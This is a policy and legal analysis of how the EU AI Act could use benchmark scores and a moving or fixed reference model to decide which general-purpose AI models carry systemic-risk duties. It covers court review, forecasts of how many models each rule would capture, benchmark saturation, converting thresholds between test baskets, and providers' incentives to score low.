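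Hacker and colleagues report the legal scholar Palumbo's broader concern that the concept of systemic risk is so vague that it is unclear how much political discretion the law delegates and to whom. Financial regulators have clearer mandates and sets of indicators for the systemic risks they supervise. A published reference model would reduce the vagueness but also show how much the Commission had been free to decide.

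Under Article 97, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object and the Council needs a qualified majority, so a few governments cannot block the act. Neither institution can amend the act, but either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

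This procedure is too slow for the study's recommendation to update the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. If the Commission adopted a new reference model on 1 January, it would normally take effect on 1 April at the earliest. If Parliament or the Council extended the period, the earliest date would be 1 July, when the next update would already be due.

The delegated act could set a mechanical rule, such as using the best model released at least a year earlier as the reference, and let the AI Office apply it. Parliament and the Council could object to the rule, and the AI Office would only run the tests and publish the result. If the act instead let the AI Office pick any model it considered suitable, Parliament and the Council could not object to each new choice, and a court would be more likely to find the arrangement unlawful.

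### Reasons, equal treatment and legal certainty

The Commission must give reasons for its legal acts, so it would have to explain why it chose a particular reference model. It could not rely on the JRC study by Hobbhahn and colleagues for that explanation, because they chose GPT-4o arbitrarily. The explanation would need to cover the model's known abilities, the risks that begin at about that level, and the number of providers affected.

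Proportionality requires that the duties suit their purpose and go no further than necessary. The right to contest a classification helps meet this requirement, because it lets the provider of an unusual model argue that the duties should not apply. The Commission should therefore keep that right if it adds a benchmark threshold. A model might reach the reference score only because its training data included the test questions, and its provider would need a chance to show this.

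Equal treatment means the Commission must not treat comparable cases differently without an objective reason. Mistral Large scored 0.05 less than GPT-4o, well within the margin of error, so its provider and OpenAI are in very similar positions. Treating them differently would not by itself make the threshold unlawful. In *Arcelor* (2008), steelmakers complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered them but not the plastics and aluminium industries. The Court of Justice found the industries comparable but accepted the difference because the EU had objective reasons for starting with a limited number of sectors.

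The Commission would need reasons of that kind. If it chose GPT-4o, the first model below the threshold would be from Mistral, a French company, and competitors might suspect that the Commission had set the threshold to exempt that model. The Commission could best guard against this suspicion by choosing the reference model by published criteria before calculating the scores of nearby models. Equal treatment also requires the same test settings for every provider.

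Legal certainty requires that companies can know the rules in advance. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether the authority should publish the method, the benchmarks and the reference model. If the score determines legal duties, the authority probably has to publish them. In *Heinrich* (2009), airport security removed a passenger from a plane for carrying tennis rackets. The list of prohibited items was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation, and the Court of Justice ruled that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. A secret reference model would have the same defect. Secret test questions are easier to defend, as long as the provider knows what they test and what score it has to reach.

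A change of reference model would also need a transition period. Developers plan their largest training runs well in advance, and a new threshold could move a model into or out of the class after its developer had committed the money. Recalculating the benchmark weights can have the same effect on a borderline model, so the Commission should announce when each new formula will take effect and use the old one until then.

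### How a court could review the choice

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that disagrees with the Commission's view of "most advanced" would normally have to wait for a decision about its own model, such as one rejecting its arguments. It would then have two months to challenge that decision in the EU's General Court, where it could also argue that the delegated act behind the decision was unlawful. The extra duties would still apply during the case unless the court suspended them. If the Commission had imposed a fine, the Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase it.

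EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion over complex technical questions and intervene only if it has made a manifest error or ignored relevant facts. But they do examine the calculations. In 2022, the General Court annulled a delegated act that classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens. To calculate how much the particles would burden the lungs, the scientific committee had used a density that did not reflect how the particles clump together. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025.

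The JRC table would be vulnerable to the same kind of challenge because it contains known test failures that affect the weights. A provider just above the threshold could show that leaving out the faulty rows changes whether Qwen2.5-72B scores above or below GPT-4o. The choice of GPT-4o over, say, Claude 3 Opus would be much harder to challenge if the Commission had explained it, since judges are reluctant to replace a reasoned policy choice with their own.

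### The slow revision of the threshold

The Commission has discussed a new threshold since at least 2025 but has not yet adopted one. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the subject separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

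In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note prioritised a review of the compute threshold but listed the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised". It was unclear whether this meant the criteria would not be finished in 2026. If the item refers to Annex XIII, which contains the benchmark criterion, a higher compute figure is closer to adoption than a benchmark-based threshold. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to changing the compute figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

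The AI Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary" but sets no deadline, which makes it hard to force a decision. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the General Court found that the Commission had broken the law by failing to define which chemicals disrupt hormones, but the legislation in that case required delegated acts by December 2013. Under the AI Act, a government would first have to prove that an update had become necessary. Its best evidence would be the large number of models expected to pass 10^25 FLOP.

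The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but in September Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. So when the Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, the original threshold applied. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement included the extra duties for the most advanced models.

The new powers would also help the Commission to use benchmarks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026), the AI Office can now demand technical documents and arrange independent evaluations with API access to the model. It can therefore check the results that a provider submits, or test a new model and a reference model under the same conditions. The newsletter adds that the AI Office still intends to rely mainly on technical discussions with providers and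 to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

The Commission has not filled the gap with formal standards either. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to develop any for general-purpose models. In the same month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. A benchmark threshold would add to the AI Office's workload, because its staff would have to maintain the table of scores, replace outdated tests and check results from providers with a strong interest in the outcome.

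## How strict should the reference model be, and should it move with the frontier?

If a regulator picks a reference model that is too weak, providers of models that pose little risk have to meet the extra duties, while a reference that is too strong leaves some dangerous models exempt. Benchmark scores track danger only loosely, so raising the threshold exempts more harmless models but also more dangerous ones.

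### Who bears the cost of each error

Providers bear most of the cost of unnecessary regulation. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider that follows the Code must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Act also requires testing, incident reporting and security work. A company the size of OpenAI can absorb this, but a start-up with 30 employees might have to take several of them off product work. European customers also lose out if a provider delays a release or stays away from the EU market.

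When the duties don't cover a dangerous model, the public bears most of the harm. The victims may never have used the model. For example, an attacker could use it to disable a hospital's computers, which would harm the patients. The provider would probably pay for only a small part of the damage, so it has too little reason to take expensive precautions voluntarily.

A simple calculation shows how the two costs affect the threshold. Let p be the probability that a model causes a disaster if nobody regulates it, L the damage, r the share of the risk that the duties remove, and C the cost of complying. The duties are worthwhile if

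p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance costs €5 million per model, the duties remove a fifth of the risk, and the disaster would cost €10 billion. The duties then pay for themselves if the probability p that a model would cause the disaster without them exceeds 0.25%, or one in 400. At that level, 399 of every 400 regulated models would never have caused the disaster, but regulating all of them would still be reasonable. If the damage were only €1 billion, p would have to reach 2.5%. Nobody knows the real quantities well, but a regulator that fears very large harms should accept many unnecessary classifications.

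The calculation leaves out the regulator's capacity. The AI Office has limited staff, and every harmless model they review takes time away from the dangerous ones. Past a certain point, lowering the threshold could therefore make the public less safe.

### A fixed reference model

A regulator can keep the same reference model for years, but the number of models that match it may grow quickly. Suppose the Commission had chosen GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. No other model had then reached GPT-5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a model's capability from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on and sets GPT-5's score at 150. In Epoch AI's data, six models had reached 150 by the end of 2025, 13 by the end of March 2026, and 41, from ten developers, by mid-August. The Commission would count some of these versions as a single model, so its totals would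 be lower, but they would still grow fast.

The main argument for a fixed reference is that a model does not become less dangerous when a better one comes out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 152 on the ECI, about ten points below the best model at the time. An attacker can use any model that is good enough to break into a browser, even if better models exist.

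But a given capability can become less dangerous as defences improve. The Firefox attacks depended on the delay between publishing a fix and installing it. If browser makers shortened that delay, perhaps with the help of stronger models, GLM 5.3 would pose less of a threat. Defences against a biological weapon would probably improve more slowly, because they require vaccines, equipment and trained people. A fixed reference therefore seems to suit biological risks better than cyberattacks.

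### A moving reference model

A moving reference rises as the best models improve. This fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It also concentrates supervision on the models that people know least about. After a year of wide use, researchers and customers know much more about what a model can do and how it fails. Nobody has that experience with a new leading model, so even a modest improvement could cause harm that nobody expected.

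The drawback is that a model can leave the class without becoming any safer. Its provider could then stop monitoring for incidents while millions of people still used the model. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Hobbhahn and colleagues call lowering the threshold "counter-intuitive" because capabilities keep improving. Under their proposal, a model that had dropped out would therefore be unlikely to return, even if researchers later found a dangerous use for it.

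Whether the threshold should be fixed or move with the frontier depends largely on where the danger comes from. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) argues that a relative compute threshold is preferable only to the extent that risk depends on a model's distance from the frontier and not on its absolute scale. Distance and scale probably both matter, so a regulator that could use only one general score would have to decide which matters more. The Act's wording favours the relative approach.

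### How many models each approach would capture

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed and moving compute thresholds. They projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year in the median case. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this compute among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest typically took about 90%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

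| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest training run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

Comparing 165 with 15 exaggerates the advantage of a moving threshold, because 165 is a running total and 15 counts one year's releases. Based on the medians, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028, so it is fairer to compare 48 with 15. That difference is still large, and it grows every year. The 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models in total above 10^25 FLOP and seven to 35 new models near the frontier.

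The early evidence fits the forecast. The method estimates that 23 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. By April 2025 the count was about 30, almost exactly on the path to 45 by the end of the year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon cross the threshold, which also fits the forecast of 32 new ones that year. The researchers' own check is less convincing. Their intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they used data from those years to build the method.

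The EU could regulate more or fewer models than the forecast predicts. The forecast includes models that nobody offers in Europe and image generators that may not count as general-purpose, but it leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and the underlying database omits some less prominent models.

These forecasts concern compute, and a moving capability threshold might not keep the class as small. In mid-August 2026, the best model at least a year old was GPT-5, so a threshold with a one-year lag would have captured the same 41 models as one fixed at GPT-5 in 2025. The two thresholds differ only after that, as the moving one rises and the fixed one stays at 150. To keep the class small from the start, a regulator needs a short lag as well as a moving reference.

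### When the leading group has no clear edge

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose setting the threshold just below the weakest of the "most advanced" models. This rule is easy to apply if a wide gap separates that group from the rest. But they do not explain how to identify the group, and in their own example the gap below GPT-4o is only 0.05.

A regulator could instead set the threshold at the widest gap between neighboring scores. In the top half of the JRC table, that gap is 0.44, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It is more than three times the typical error of such a comparison (about 0.13), so it probably reflects a real difference. A threshold there would leave six models in the class, compared with nine if GPT-4o set the threshold. It would also be easier to defend, because a small error in the scores on either side of the gap would not change the list.

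The data for mid-August 2026 offer no such break. Among the 41 models at or above 150 on the ECI, the average gap between neighboring scores is only 0.3 points. The only gap of more than one point is between GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1, and GPT-5.6 Terra, at 158.9. Even their 90% ranges overlap, running from 158.7 to 164.4 for Sol and from 156.4 to 161.4 for Terra. OpenAI released both models on the same day. Any gap could also close if the next model released scores in the middle of it.

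The regulator could instead include every model that it can't reliably distinguish from the leader. In the August data, that would be 11 models, counting the leader, Claude Fable 5, and the 10 whose 90% ranges overlapped with its range. But this rule can include a model because its score was measured less precisely, while leaving out one that scored higher. GPT-5.3 Codex, with 156.2, would be included because its range was wide, while GPT-5.4, with 156.5 and a narrower range, would be left out.

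When there is no gap, the regulator has to set the threshold by some other rule, such as a fixed time lag, a fixed distance from the leader or a target number of models. The rule will be somewhat arbitrary, but providers can plan for it if the regulator publishes it in advance.

### A one-year lag in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest ECI score, 174. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A regulator that wanted to include every model within a year of the frontier could set the threshold 14 points below the current record, at 160.

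At least ten models would qualify. Hong reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index, and GPT-6 Astra has a score of 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 level with GPT-6 Astra in October and gave Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 each. The other four are Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored between 161 and 163 in the August data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google developed all ten.

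Many well-known models would fall short on their August scores, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4), xAI's Grok 4.6 (156.2) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (155.2). So would the leading open-weight models in that data: Kimi K3 (157.3), DeepSeek V4 Pro (155.2) and GLM-5.2 (152.0).

The result changes if the regulator applies the lag by date, so that the reference is the best model released at least a year ago. On 5 December 2026, that model is Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.1. On 11 December, GPT-5.2 Pro replaces it, with a score of 155.1.

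| Rule | Threshold | Models at or above it | Which of the three open-weight models qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best current score minus 14 | 160 | 10 | none |
| Best model a year old, from 11 December | 155.1 | 26 | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Best model a year old, on 5 December | 153.1 | 36 | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| GPT-5, fixed since August 2025 | 150 | 47 | all three |

The counts are minimums because they add only the six leading models named above to the August data. The two versions of the lag differ because Fable 5.2 scores well above the trend, which would have put the best model at about 169 in early December. Subtracting 14 points from its score therefore does not give the best score of a year ago. The 14-point figure would also need revising whenever the pace of progress changed. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only about six points a year.

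Another weakness of subtracting from the record is that one exceptional release can free a company's competitors from their duties. Before Fable 5.2, the record was 169 and the threshold would have been 155. Fable 5.2 would have immediately raised the threshold to 160, and 16 models in the August data, including Kimi K3, would have left the class. A lag by date avoids this because a new model affects the threshold only a year later, which gives everyone time to prepare.

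A one-year lag would also usually include the best open-weight and Chinese models, while a three-month lag would usually miss them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. In another analysis, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The right lag may also depend on the risk. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, a larger gap than the average for general capability.

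Neither version of the rule can be more precise than the scores it uses. Lee gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164, two points below the later figure. Epoch AI also changed its method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable. Adding two points to all the August scores would bring GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro above 160, and adding three would also bring in Kimi K3.

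### Combining a moving threshold with a fixed one

A regulator can combine the two approaches by adding an absolute floor, a fixed level of danger at which a model stays in the class however far the frontier has moved. If the regulator expressed this level as a general score, the threshold would be whichever was lower:

threshold = min(moving threshold, fixed danger level)

With a moving threshold of 160 and a danger level of 155, a model would need a score of 155 to be in the class, so Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would stay in it. But once the moving threshold passes the danger level, the combined threshold stops rising and covers more and more models, as a fixed reference does.

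Separate tests for dangerous skills would make a better floor than a general score. A model would be in the class if it reached either the moving general threshold or a fixed score on a dangerous-skill test, such as one measuring help with biological weapons. A provider could then get an older model out of the class by removing the dangerous skill, which would not work if the floor were a general score. The regulator could also raise the fixed level when defences improved. However, a fixed level of danger does not obviously fit the Act's legal definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative.

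The rules for joining and leaving the class could also differ. A new model would join by reaching the current reference, but it would leave only after its provider had shown that no serious risk remained. This would protect the public by preventing models from leaving automatically when the reference rises, but the class would shrink slowly and the AI Office would have to review each departure.

Graduated duties would deal with the growing number of models more directly. Kumar and Manning suggest making the burden on less risky models more proportionate while expanding the regulator's capacity. For independent audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend basic scrutiny of all developers within a year of the frontier and, as a near-term goal, deeper scrutiny of the companies closest to it, with more access to confidential information. A regulator could similarly require full evaluations of the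 ten models above 160 and only incident reporting and basic security for those between 150 and 160. Because these lighter duties cost less, they are worth imposing on a wider class of models, including ones less likely to cause a disaster.

The Act has only one class with extra duties, so separate tiers would probably require an amendment. In the meantime, the Code of Practice allows some flexibility because it calls for "appropriate" resources, a commitment the Commission's study interprets in light of proportionality. A provider of an older, well-understood model could reasonably argue that it needs a smaller risk team.

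### What France, Germany and the experts want

The public debate in the EU has so far been about the compute threshold, which France and Germany want to raise to help their companies. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio and the other experts who support a revision also want a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets a provider contest its classification, so the mechanism would presumably make this easier or more predictable. The two demands fit together reasonably well, because a low threshold is less of a burden when providers of harmless models have an effective way to get them exempted.

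Raising the compute threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, would only temporarily reduce the number of regulated models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 24 models exceed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, the same number that had exceeded 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. The change would therefore give the Commission about two years before it had to regulate as many models again.

Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP could also exclude some of the best models. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, the higher threshold would have excluded the most capable model of August 2025. It would also still exclude efficient models that are already below the current threshold. Kimi K2.5, for example, came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated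 compute.

A capability threshold might give France and Germany more of what they want. Mistral's best model in the August data, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 142.5, about the level of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. Mistral's model would fall below every threshold in the table above, however much compute the company had used. The companies that would take on new duties are mostly Chinese developers of efficient models. This could make a benchmark threshold attractive to European governments for reasons unrelated to safety.

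### How other jurisdictions update their thresholds

Other jurisdictions mostly use fixed compute thresholds and differ in who can change them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them, which leaves the final decision to elected politicians but risks long delays. The revenue test explicitly spares smaller companies the heaviest duties without implying that their models are harmless.

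South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new statute. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold on its own initiative, but Parliament and the Council can block the change. The withdrawn US export rule came closest to a moving capability reference because it was linked to the best open-weight model.

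## How can the measure stay valid once it has legal consequences?

Benchmarks become less useful over time, whether a regulator fixes its reference model or lets it move with the frontier. Models improve until the tests no longer distinguish between them, and the questions end up in training data. Once a high score brings legal duties, a provider may also prefer a low one.

### How much room the formula has left

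A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90 under the JRC formula, and o3-mini already scored 3.11 in early 2025. Most of the remaining 1.8 points would have to come from GPQA-diamond (1.1) and MMLU-Pro (0.5). MATH level 5 and HumanEval could add less than 0.2 together, because o3-mini already had 95.2% and 97.0% on them.

Newer models have used up most of that room. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard run by a testing company, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place in September 2026 with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from November 2025, scored 90.1%. It had 91.7% on GPQA-diamond, so if it only equalled o3-mini on the other two tests, its composite score would be

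2.60 × 0.901 + 3.27 × 0.917 + 2.30 × 0.952 + 1.98 × 0.970 − 5.25 = 4.20

No later model could score more than 0.70 above that, however capable it was. For comparison, o3-mini scored 2.11 above GPT-4o, which OpenAI released only eight months earlier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) includes many harder tests, so it still separates the newer models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current version. The table compares ECI values with Vals AI's results on GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight in the JRC formula.

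| Model | ECI | GPQA-diamond | Contribution to the JRC formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 85.6% | 2.80 |
| Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 94.7% | 3.10 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 92.9% | 3.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 93.4% | 3.06 |

Fable 5.1 is almost nine points ahead of Kimi K3 on the ECI, which is more than half a year of progress at the recent pace. On GPQA-diamond, Fable 5.1 is ahead of Kimi K3 by one question out of 198, and Grok 4.6 scores higher than Fable 5.1.

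These results can't go directly into the published formula, because Vals AI tests models differently. It gives o3-mini 75.5%, where the JRC table has 66.2%, and it gives the May 2024 version of GPT-4o 50.3% instead of 43.9%. The GPT-4o difference alone would raise that model's composite score, and the threshold, by about 0.2. The estimate of 4.20 is therefore rough, but the top of the scale is almost certainly crowded.

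Crowding among the top scores matters only if the threshold is also in that range. With GPT-4o as the reference, whether a leading model scores 4.2 or 4.8 makes no difference, because both are far above the threshold. With GPT-5 as the reference, GPQA-diamond would already be a poor guide, since about 20 other models in Vals AI's table are within one standard error (2.5 points) of GPT-5's result.

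### When to retire a benchmark

Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its natural ceiling, which for accuracy is 100%. GPQA-diamond does not meet this definition, because the third-place model is still 5.3 points short. But Vals AI has already stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis has dropped it from its index.

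The rule is very strict for a short test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each of the three models could fail at most one for the test to be removed. The three best models in the JRC table failed five, eight and ten. HumanEval would stay in the basket under the study's rule, even though the study describes it as plausible that the test no longer separates leading models.

The regulator may lower the ceiling if some of a benchmark's answers are wrong. If it found nine faulty questions in GPQA-diamond, the ceiling would be 95.45%, exactly the best model's score, and all three leaders would be within a point of it. Epoch AI made a similar correction after finding errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It rescaled the scores so that the highest achievable result counts as 100%. But a regulator should count the faulty questions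 by checking them. If it inferred the ceiling from the point where scores stopped rising, it might discard the few questions that were still hard enough to be useful.

A better rule would be to retire a benchmark once the scores of models near the threshold differ by no more than the measurement error. By that standard, GPQA-diamond is no longer useful for comparing frontier models, because the first and tenth models in Vals AI's table are 2.3 points apart, which is about the standard error of such a comparison.

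### A new basket every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend six-monthly updates to the benchmarks, the thresholds, the resulting list of models and the instructions for running the tests. Saturated benchmarks would leave the basket, and others could join if they met the selection criteria. The researchers expect most changes to the instructions to concern agentic tests, where methods are less settled.

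Six months seems about right for the benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models saturate within months tests that were expected to last for years. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which was built to be hard for AI. Burden and colleagues wanted their method for identifying general-purpose models to stay relevant for about two years. A method could last that long only if the regulator kept replacing the tests.

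Artificial Analysis's experience shows how hard it is to keep an index both stable and current. It based its index on version 4 from January 2026 and held back updates during several major model launches. In September it decided that frontier models were advancing too fast for it to wait and issued an interim revision. Version 5 followed less than eight weeks later.

The same score can mean something quite different after such a revision. On 2 September, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, scored 59 on the index. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a score of 59 for Claude Opus 5.5, which had shared first place on the ECI a month earlier. A legal threshold of 59 would have covered GPT-6 Astra in early September, when it scored 61, but not in late October, when it scored 57, although nobody had changed the model.

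Changes to existing benchmarks cause such shifts too. In the September revision, Artificial Analysis also corrected the answer key of one test and changed the grading of another so that slow but correct code no longer counted as a failure. Adding models to the JRC table has a similar effect. The regulator therefore has to work out a new threshold after every revision, even if it wants to stay equally strict.

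### Carrying the threshold over to a new scale

The simplest solution is to run the new tests on the reference model and use its new score. If the company has withdrawn the model, the regulator needs other models' results on both the old and new tests to convert scores from one scale to the other.

Suppose the old threshold is 1.5, the new basket gives scores from 0 to 100, and four models have taken both.

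| Model | Old basket | New basket |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 24 |
| Q | 2.0 | 41 |
| R | 3.0 | 55 |
| S | 4.0 | 72 |

The straight line that best fits these results is

new score = 8.5 + 15.8 × old score

so the old threshold of 1.5 becomes 8.5 + 15.8 × 1.5, or 32.2.

If only R and S had taken both baskets, the line through them would put the threshold at 29.5, compared with 32.2 when all four models are used. But if S ran out of tokens on some tasks and scored 62 instead of 72, the line through R and S would put the threshold at 44.5, which could exempt a whole group of models by accident. With all four models, the same mistake would raise the threshold only to 32.7. If only one model had taken both baskets, the regulator would know one matching pair of scores but not how many new points correspond to one old point.

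R and S are also a poor choice because both are well above the threshold, so the regulator has to extend the line beyond the data. Models on both sides of the threshold would be better. They should also score somewhere in the middle on both baskets, since scores near 0 or 100% are little help in matching the scales.

Epoch AI uses the same principle on a larger scale. Its *Overview* explains that the index "stitches together" benchmarks when the same models have been tested on several of them. Anthropic built an internal version of the index using about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

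Even when many models have been scored on both baskets, a conversion between them is reliable only if both measure the same ability. If the regulator replaced four exam-style tests with four agentic ones, two models with the same old score could get very different new scores, and no conversion would fit both. The converted threshold would then reflect an average relationship that might not hold for the model being assessed.

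Errors also accumulate when a regulator converts the threshold repeatedly. If each conversion had an independent error of one point, the total error would be about two points after four revisions (two years) and more than three points after ten. Replacing one or two benchmarks at a time, and running the old and new baskets side by side for six months, would keep each error small. An open-weight reference model would avoid most of this error.

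### Why a provider might want a low score

Until now, developers have mostly wanted high scores. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate their models.

A legal threshold gives a provider an incentive to score low, since that might spare it the extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to limit the problem, because customers would take a low score as a sign of a weak model. This is convincing for the leading developers, whose models are so far above any likely threshold that only an embarrassingly low score would exempt them.

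Reputation is a much weaker safeguard near the threshold, where losing one or two percentage points could decide the classification without any customer noticing. It also weakens as a benchmark ages, because once a test is saturated, developers stop advertising their results on it and independent companies stop running it, so nobody outside the regulator sees a poor score. This is another reason to replace old benchmarks promptly.

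### The study's countermeasures

The first countermeasure is a fixed set of test instructions, because the same model can get very different results under different conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the provider, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). If the rules allowed either, a provider could advertise 99.9% and report 62.7% to the regulator. Hobbhahn and colleagues think their detailed instructions leave little room for this on question-and-answer tests but concede that agentic tests are more vulnerable.

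A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring providers to submit every result they publish, along with the settings used. It could also count the best result from any permitted setting, as Epoch AI does to capture the upper end of a model's ability. The regulator should average repeated runs within each setting, since using only the luckiest run would overstate what the model can do.

The study's second countermeasure is to forbid providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. The study suggests enforcing the ban through statistical analysis and whistleblower reports. Statistical analysis may reveal an odd pattern of results, but it is unlikely to prove intent. An employee might be able to prove it, so the ban depends heavily on whether staff know about the rule and feel safe reporting a breach. A ban on deliberate training also does not prevent accidental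 contamination, which happens when a developer collects web pages that contain the questions. This contamination raises the score, so the provider would have a reason to report it if it pushed the model over the threshold.

Finally, if the authority got "substantially better performance" using the methods the provider said it had used, the authority's result would take precedence. The study does not define what counts as substantial. Scores normally vary somewhat between runs. Suppose both sides averaged three runs of GPQA-diamond on a model at GPT-4o's level, and this variation accounted for two thirds of the squared error in a single run. Their results would then have to differ by about five percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

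The wording also covers only results obtained with the provider's own methods. If the regulator got a much higher result with another permitted method, the provider could argue that its own lower result should stand. The rule would be stronger if the regulator's result prevailed whenever the regulator had followed the published instructions.

There is some evidence that providers report scores accurately. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-diamond scores with its own and found no significant differences. The gap was 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Qwen 3. But Epoch AI checked only one model per developer, on one benchmark. More importantly, those developers wanted high scores and had no legal reason to want low ones, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how providers would behave under a threshold.

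### Public or hidden questions

Hobbhahn and colleagues want every question to be public and downloadable so that providers can test their own models. A provider can then calculate its score before release, check whether the questions are sound and challenge a result it considers wrong. Outside researchers can do the same, which also guards against mistakes by the regulator.

Making benchmarks public risks contamination, because questions can end up in the next model's training data, possibly without the developer knowing. The study therefore allows for hidden test sets, and for a service through which providers could run hidden benchmarks without seeing the questions in advance. These proposals conflict with its rule that providers should be able to download everything, and the study leaves the choice to the authority.

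In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% and said the share would rise further in version 5. Some of this material is only partly hidden. For CritPt, a physics benchmark, the company counts the solutions as private but not the problems.

Hidden questions are harder to contest, and errors in them may go unnoticed longer because fewer people can look for them. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and more than 40% of its first version turned out to have errors. Public tests are not reliably better. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

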